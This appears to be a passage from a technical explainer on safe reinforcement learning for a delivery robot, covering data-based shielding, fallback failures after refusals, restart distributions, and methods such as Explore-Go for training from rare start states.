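Part of this agreement is built into the measure, which counts every step after a collision as a violation, so a policy that crashes early scores badly. The method also requires running each policy on the new tasks, which already shows how many it solves. The certificate adds an indication of where in a run progress stopped. It gives no guarantee for new starts, because the theorem covers only the demonstrated runs, and on an unseen task the network may be wrong instead of the policy.

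### Shielding from a fixed dataset

A shield blocks individual actions instead of refusing whole episodes. Shields normally need a trusted model of the environment. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build one from recorded data, given a list of unsafe and target states and knowledge of which transitions are possible:

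1. Estimate the probability of each transition from its count in the dataset, and put a confidence interval around it.
2. For each action, compute the lowest probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state that the intervals allow, assuming the safest choices afterwards.
3. Allow the action only if that probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the permitted risk.

All the intervals hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, and when they do, every allowed action also meets the limit in the real environment. This is true from every state, so changing the mix of starting states doesn't affect the guarantee.

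The dataset determines how many actions pass. Suppose 1,000 transitions share a δ of 10%, and an action beside a kerb either brings the robot straight to safety or fails. If every recorded attempt succeeded, Hoeffding's inequality gives these limits, leaving out a correction for small counts:

| Recorded attempts, all successful | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 36% |
| 124 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 99% |
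| 5 million | 99.9% |

The 12 recorded reversals in the earlier example would be too few to allow reversing at θ = 20%. Hoeffding's inequality is very loose for success rates near 100%. An exact binomial limit would reach 99.9% with fewer than 10,000 attempts, and Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter intervals are possible.

In a state with little data, every action may fail the check. The theorem assumes that this never happens, but when it does, the program allows the action closest to the limit and any others nearly as good. An assessor should treat such a start as one to refuse.

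A policy that takes only allowed actions can also exceed the permitted risk over an episode. For example, an action might cause a collision 5% of the time and otherwise return the robot to where it was, with a safe exit still available. With a threshold of θ = 20%, the check allows this action every time because it doesn't count risks already taken. A robot that tried it up to ten times would have about a 40% chance of crashing.

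Galesloot and colleagues added the shield to two existing methods for improving on an old policy. One of them, SPIBB, keeps the old policy's behaviour wherever data are scarce, which is dangerous if the old policy was unsafe there. The shielded version first removes blocked actions from the old policy. They tested both methods on four simulated problems and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

With small datasets, the shielded versions did better on average and in the worst 1% of runs, but the unshielded ones mostly caught up as data grew. The difference was largest in a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, where the worst ten shielded runs beat the unshielded average at every dataset size. On a grid with holes in the ice, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal. More data could make the shielded version of the old policy worse, because narrower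 intervals let riskier actions pass at the same θ. The experiments used the same starting states for data collection and deployment.

### When stopping is not safe

All these methods need a fallback after a refusal. The delivery robot's gate acts before the motors turn on, while a courier is standing beside the robot, so a refusal usually causes only a delay. A vehicle already in traffic has no comparable point at which to refuse.

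On November 17, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi got stuck on trolley tracks in San Diego, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. The crossing gates came down, and the car reversed through one of them to get off the tracks. No train hit it. Staying stopped would have been the most dangerous choice, and a rule against driving through barriers would have kept the car there.

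Waiting for help can cause problems that develop more slowly. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that taxis idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes two of the company's cars that stood at an intersection for 50 minutes until a driver behind them called the police. Such situations are hard to list in advance. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that as Waymo expanded to 15 US cities, its cars kept meeting situations they had no set response for.

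In medicine, too, if a policy that sets drug doses abstains halfway through treatment, the patient still gets some dose, even if it is zero. Suddenly stopping a drug that supports blood pressure can be as harmful as giving the wrong amount. Handing over to a doctor helps only if one is available and can quickly learn what the policy has done so far.

The main guarantee in *Learning When to Stop* counts costs only up to the moment of stopping, so a car that halts on railway tracks could satisfy it. The paper therefore also analyses a version in which the expert takes over and costs are counted until the end of the episode. A policy then can't score well by driving into a hopeless position and handing over. But this version assumes that the expert takes control at once, while a remote operator may need a minute to understand the scene.

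An assessor can include the fallback in the failure rate. For the robot with its gate, accepted starts lead to failures in 0.14% of all starts, and the gate refuses 18.8%. If the fallback fails with probability g after a refusal, then

total failure rate = 0.14% + 18.8% × g.

| Failure rate of the fallback | Total failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.14% |
| 0.3% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 0.33% |
| 4.8% | 1.04% |

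If the fallback fails 4.8% of the time, the gate provides no benefit. Even with a perfect fallback, this gate alone can't bring the total failure rate down to the advertised 0.1%. The fallback's failure rate has to be measured on the refused starts, where conditions are worst. It may also rise when many robots refuse at once, as they would after snowfall, because the same few operators have to handle them all.

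A simple fallback, such as braking and standing still, is easier to certify than a learned policy. It has to be certified for its own set of starts, and for the whole time until a person takes over. The robot can then run the learned policy if a start lies in the policy's set, and stop if it lies only in the fallback's. The manufacturer has to keep the robot from starting in places that are in neither set, such as a tram track.

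## Choosing the start states to train on

A gate that blocks starts beside kerbs doesn't make the delivery robot better at handling them. To improve the policy, the manufacturer has to train it from starts beside kerbs, and can use these much more often than they will occur in deployment. A test estimates an average over the deployment mix of start states, so its starts have to match that mix or be weighted to correct for the difference. Training starts need neither, because the best policy is the same for every mix. The mix affects only how close training gets to that policy in each state.

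Common algorithms learn slowly in states they rarely visit. Policy gradient methods repeatedly adjust a policy in the direction that raises its average reward fastest. Xiao gives this direction for a policy with separate action probabilities in each state:

gradient at state s = (how often the policy visits s) × (values of the actions in s) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor. A state that the robot visits in 0.01% of its steps barely affects the update, however badly the robot behaves there.

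Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly learning can stall when a policy rarely visits important states. Their first example is a row of 50 states with a reward at one end. In each state, two actions lead away from the reward and one leads towards it. Starting from the far end, a policy that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the reward, and until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. If runs started equally often from all 50 states, about one in 50 would begin next to the reward. In another example, a policy initially spends 20% of its time in one of two states. As its behaviour in the other state improves, that share drops to one in ten million, and learning stalls.

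### The restart distribution and the mismatch coefficient

Kakade and Langford's remedy is a restart distribution μ, which the trainer chooses and which need not resemble the real starts. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose actions have a higher average advantage. The advantage of an action is the gain from taking it once and then continuing with the current policy. The algorithm mixes a little of the better policy into the current one and repeats, stopping when no policy offers an average advantage above some small ε. That average covers the states the current policy visits when its runs start from μ. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final policy satisfies

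loss in deployment ≤ ε × M / (1 − γ), where M = largest value over states s of d*(s) / d(s).

The loss is the gap between the final policy and an optimal one. In the mismatch coefficient M, d*(s) is how often an optimal policy visits s from the deployment starts, and d(s) is how often the trained policy visits s from μ. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because small advantages add up over an episode. M resembles the coverage coefficient of a fixed dataset, but the trainer can reduce M by choosing different starts.

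If the trained robot spends its time in much the same states as an optimal one would from each start, M is roughly at most the density ratio of the starts. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, the loss is up to 0.2 for a ratio of 20 and up to 0.018 for a ratio of 1.8.

Kakade and Langford also give a version that doesn't depend on the trained policy. At least a share 1 − γ of the discounted visits go to the starting state itself, so d(s) ≥ (1 − γ) × μ(s) and

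M ≤ (largest value of d*(s) / μ(s)) / (1 − γ).

The distribution mismatch coefficient is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often an optimal policy visits a state to how often training starts there. It is infinite if the policy visits any state where training never starts. So it helps to start some training runs partway along a delivery route, including at places where no delivery will begin. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing these start states using prior knowledge of where a good policy goes.

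The coefficient can also affect how long training takes. Xiao's bound on the number of updates for the basic projected policy gradient method grows with the square of a mismatch coefficient, so lowering that coefficient from 20 to 1.8 would cut the bound about 120-fold. For natural policy gradient, which rescales the updates, a known bound that assumes exact gradients doesn't depend on the coefficient. Both bounds are upper limits, so they can't be used to predict how much training time a particular robot would save.

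### More rare starts, fewer ordinary ones

Suppose the manufacturer replaces a random 10% of its training starts with rare ones. The rare share becomes 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%, and the density ratio falls from 20 to 0.20 / 0.109, or about 1.8. Raising the share to 20% would only reduce the ratio further to 1, so the first change brings most of the benefit.

Out of 10,000 training episodes, 8,910 now have ordinary starts instead of 9,900. If the policy can represent the right behaviour for both kinds of start, the standard error of anything it learns from ordinary starts alone rises by only about 5%. If it can't, accuracy on ordinary starts suffers more. The earlier model that predicts one stopping distance for every start would now predict 22.2 cm instead of 20.2 cm. Its error for ordinary starts would grow from 0.2 cm to 2.2 cm, while its prediction beside a kerb would still be almost 18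 cm too short.

Kakade and Langford warn that when the available policies are limited, the best one under the training start distribution μ may do poorly from the real start states. They suggest mixing some real start states into μ, though even then an update can't always improve performance under both distributions.

The new mix also changes the average failure rate that engineers see during training. If a policy fails from 0.05% of ordinary starts and 5% of rare ones, its average would rise from 0.1% to 0.59% even though the policy is no worse. Engineers should therefore track the failure rates for ordinary and rare starts separately.

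A density ratio of 1.8 for the group doesn't measure the variety within it. If all the extra episodes begin at the same 60 kerbs, the policy may memorise those kerbs.

### When clumsy early attempts are enough

A policy can sometimes learn to handle start states that training left out, because its early mistakes carry it into new states. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) analyses when this happens. In the systems it studies, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the command, and the controller is also linear. Training minimises the squared distance from a target, summed over H steps, with no penalty on commands. The controller can push the state in any direction.

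A robot on a flat surface gives a two-dimensional example. Its state is its distance east and north of a target, and each command is added to its position. The controller has four adjustable numbers:

east command = a × east + b × north

north command = c × east + d × north

Training always begins 1 m east of the target. The best values are a = −1 and c = 0, which bring the robot to the target in one step. During training, b and d are always multiplied by a northward distance of zero, so the training data don't determine their values.

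When the robot starts 1 m north of the target and b = 0, its path depends on d. If d = −1, it reaches the target in one step. If d = 0, it never moves. If d = 1, its distance from the target doubles at every step and passes a kilometre after ten. All three controllers perform perfectly in training. If policy gradient starts with all four numbers at zero, it never changes b or d, so the trained robot stays where it is. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that a controller trained this way gives no command when the state is at right angles to every state visited in training.

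The result changes if the system's own motion carries it in the missing direction. Suppose the eastward and northward distances swap at every step before the command takes effect. An untrained robot that starts 1 m east is 1 m north after one step, east again after two, and so on. Correcting an error early helps at every later step, so the first training update weights each visit by the number of steps left. Over ten steps, the eastward visits get 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 30 and the northward ones get 9 + 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 25. With the step size that Razin and colleagues chose, this update removes all of the eastward error and 25/30 of the northward error. The remaining sixth of the northward error is 2.8% of the original when both are squared.

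Their general bound for a system that cycles through D directions in this way, with H a multiple of D, is

remaining squared error / squared error with no correction ≤ 4(D − 1)² / (H + D)².

With two directions, it gives 2.8% for 10 steps and 0.04% for 100 steps. All of this learning comes from the untrained controller's first attempt, because after one update the robot goes straight from its eastward start to the target and never visits the north again.

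For systems with random dynamics, Razin and colleagues prove that one small update reduces the error from unseen starts on average. The guaranteed reduction is tiny, about one part in 65 billion with five dimensions and five steps. In experiments of that size, full training reduced the error substantially but did not eliminate it. The theorem therefore shows that the effect exists, but it doesn't provide a figure that an assessor could use.

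Razin and colleagues also trained neural networks to control two nonlinear systems in simulation. One network learned to hold a pendulum upright from two starts, each about 29° from vertical. The pendulum also ended within about 2° of upright from five unseen starts, including hanging straight down. Another network learned to hold a small quadcopter at a height of 1 m from seven starts between 0.75 m and 1.25 m. Both systems fall when the network is untrained, so early training passes through lower positions.

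The quadcopter's unseen start states were all at a height of 0.5 m. After one second of simulated flight, three of the five runs were within 4 cm of the target height and a fourth was at 0.88 m. The fifth was at 0.5 m, tilted by about 40° and falling at 3.2 m/s. Razin and colleagues call the overall result near-perfect based on an average cost, but for a safety case it matters that one of the five runs appears to have crashed. Performance also declined as the start states got further from those used in training.

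For comparison, they deliberately trained a second quadcopter controller to fail from the unseen starts. It still brought the quadcopter to within about 1 cm of the target height from all seven training starts. A controller can therefore perform well from the training starts and fail from all others.

The theory doesn't explain why the quadcopter also coped with starts displaced sideways, since an uncontrolled fall doesn't lead there. A delivery robot might not benefit from early mistakes. If it begins by imitating skilled drivers, it may rarely hit a kerb, and hitting one on a real street would be undesirable.

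### Ways to widen the starts

Uniform resets give every state, or every group of states, the same share of training starts. Xiao notes that with S states, no density ratio can then exceed S, whatever the deployment mix. For the robot's two groups, an even split gives a ratio of 1.6, and no deployment mix could raise it above 2. However, ordinary starts fall to half of training. With thousands of groups, most of the training may go to starts that rarely occur.

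Another source of starts is an earlier policy. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum*, train on a series of gradually harder tasks with a method called ROLLIN. For each new task, the training starts are

μ = β × (states that the previous task's policy visits) + (1 − β) × (original starts).

The original starts keep at least 1 − β times their old frequency, or 90% of it when β = 0.1. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, progress through the series after 3 million steps rose from 38% to 55% in one setting and stayed at 38% in another. On simulated running tasks, the differences were mostly small. These figures measure learning speed, not safety from unfamiliar starts.

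*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) describes Explore-Go, a method that needs no earlier task. Each training episode begins with a random number of steps in which the agent explores and ignores the reward. The state it reaches becomes its starting state, and the main policy learns only from the steps that follow. The exploratory phase is not used in testing.

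Training from a wider range of start states can stop an agent from learning misleading patterns. In a small example, each of four training tasks has its own background colour and start position, so the agent can choose the right first move from the colour alone. An ordinary agent learns to rely on colour and fails on a new background. With Explore-Go, the agent sees every position against every colour and does much better on a new background. A delivery robot could similarly learn to rely on brick to recognise kerbs if all its training kerbs were on brick streets.

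Weltevrede and colleagues tested Explore-Go in Four Rooms, a grid of rooms joined by doorways, with 200 training layouts and 200 layouts that the agent could not reach during training. Explore-Go improved results on the unseen layouts with two learning algorithms. It also did so in a first-person maze from the video game Doom. The comparisons counted the exploratory steps, so Explore-Go made these gains with less training data.

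In Four Rooms, an agent that explored throughout training tried more state-action combinations than Explore-Go did, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse on unseen layouts. Many of its estimates relied on actions it had never tried, as happens with a fixed dataset. Explore-Go instead lets the policy act from the new state onwards and learns from the outcome.

In an earlier paper on the method, *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) tested it on the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark, with five repetitions each. The method seemed to help in three games and slightly hurt performance in two, with no clear difference in the other 11. They suspect that their exploration was too weak to find interesting new start states, in which case the method mostly wastes steps.

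*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* concentrates on starts whose safety is in doubt. It first trains a policy in the usual way and records 1,000 runs. It then fits two barrier certificates, a strict inner one and a more generous outer one, to a compressed description of the states. Further training begins from states between the two. The table gives the lower and upper bounds on the probability of breaking a safety rule, for a simulated four-legged robot (Ant) and a cart that balances a pole (CartPole):

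| Further training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% to 41% | 21% to 48% |
| More of the same | 20% to 45% | 21% to 43% |
| Curriculum adversarial training, a rival method | 9% to 24% | 10% to 19% |
| Starts between the two certificates | 9% to 18% | 10% to 15% |

The targeted starts gave the lowest upper bounds, but even 15% is far above the robot's advertised 0.1%.

### The need for a simulator or a safe reset

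All these methods assume that someone can put the system into the chosen state or let it wander there safely. Kakade and Langford point out that this requires less than a full model of the dynamics, but much more than a single stream of experience without restarts. A configurable simulator makes this easy. When no such simulator exists, *Scenario Generation* falls back on restarting from known starting states whose recorded runs led to doubtful ones. For the robot, these starting states would be spots on open pavement from which it tended to drift towards the kerb. Most steps in such runs would still be ordinary driving.

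With the physical robot, a person has to set up each rare start on a closed street and stand ready to stop the motors. At three minutes each, 1,090 rare starts would take about 55 hours. The manufacturer could do most of the training in simulation and use the street only for kerbs where the simulator is least reliable.

### Starts that remain out of reach

Weltevrede and colleagues call a state reachable if some sequence of actions can lead to it from a training start state. A policy that acts optimally in every reachable state is also optimal from any reachable deployment start, but it has no such guarantee from an unreachable one. Explore-Go's gains on unseen layouts show that training in other states can help, though the policy may still fail completely on a particular layout.

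Exploration can take the delivery robot from open pavement to a nearby kerb, but it can't bend a wheel and set the robot down somewhere new, as a person might during a manual recovery. Engineers can add bent wheels to a simulator, but only if they think of them. The generator in *Scenario Generation* learned from states that earlier runs encountered, so it is also unlikely to produce anything wholly new. If the manufacturer's district has no tram tracks, the robot can't practise on them until an engineer adds some to the simulator or a courier sets the robot down beside a real one.
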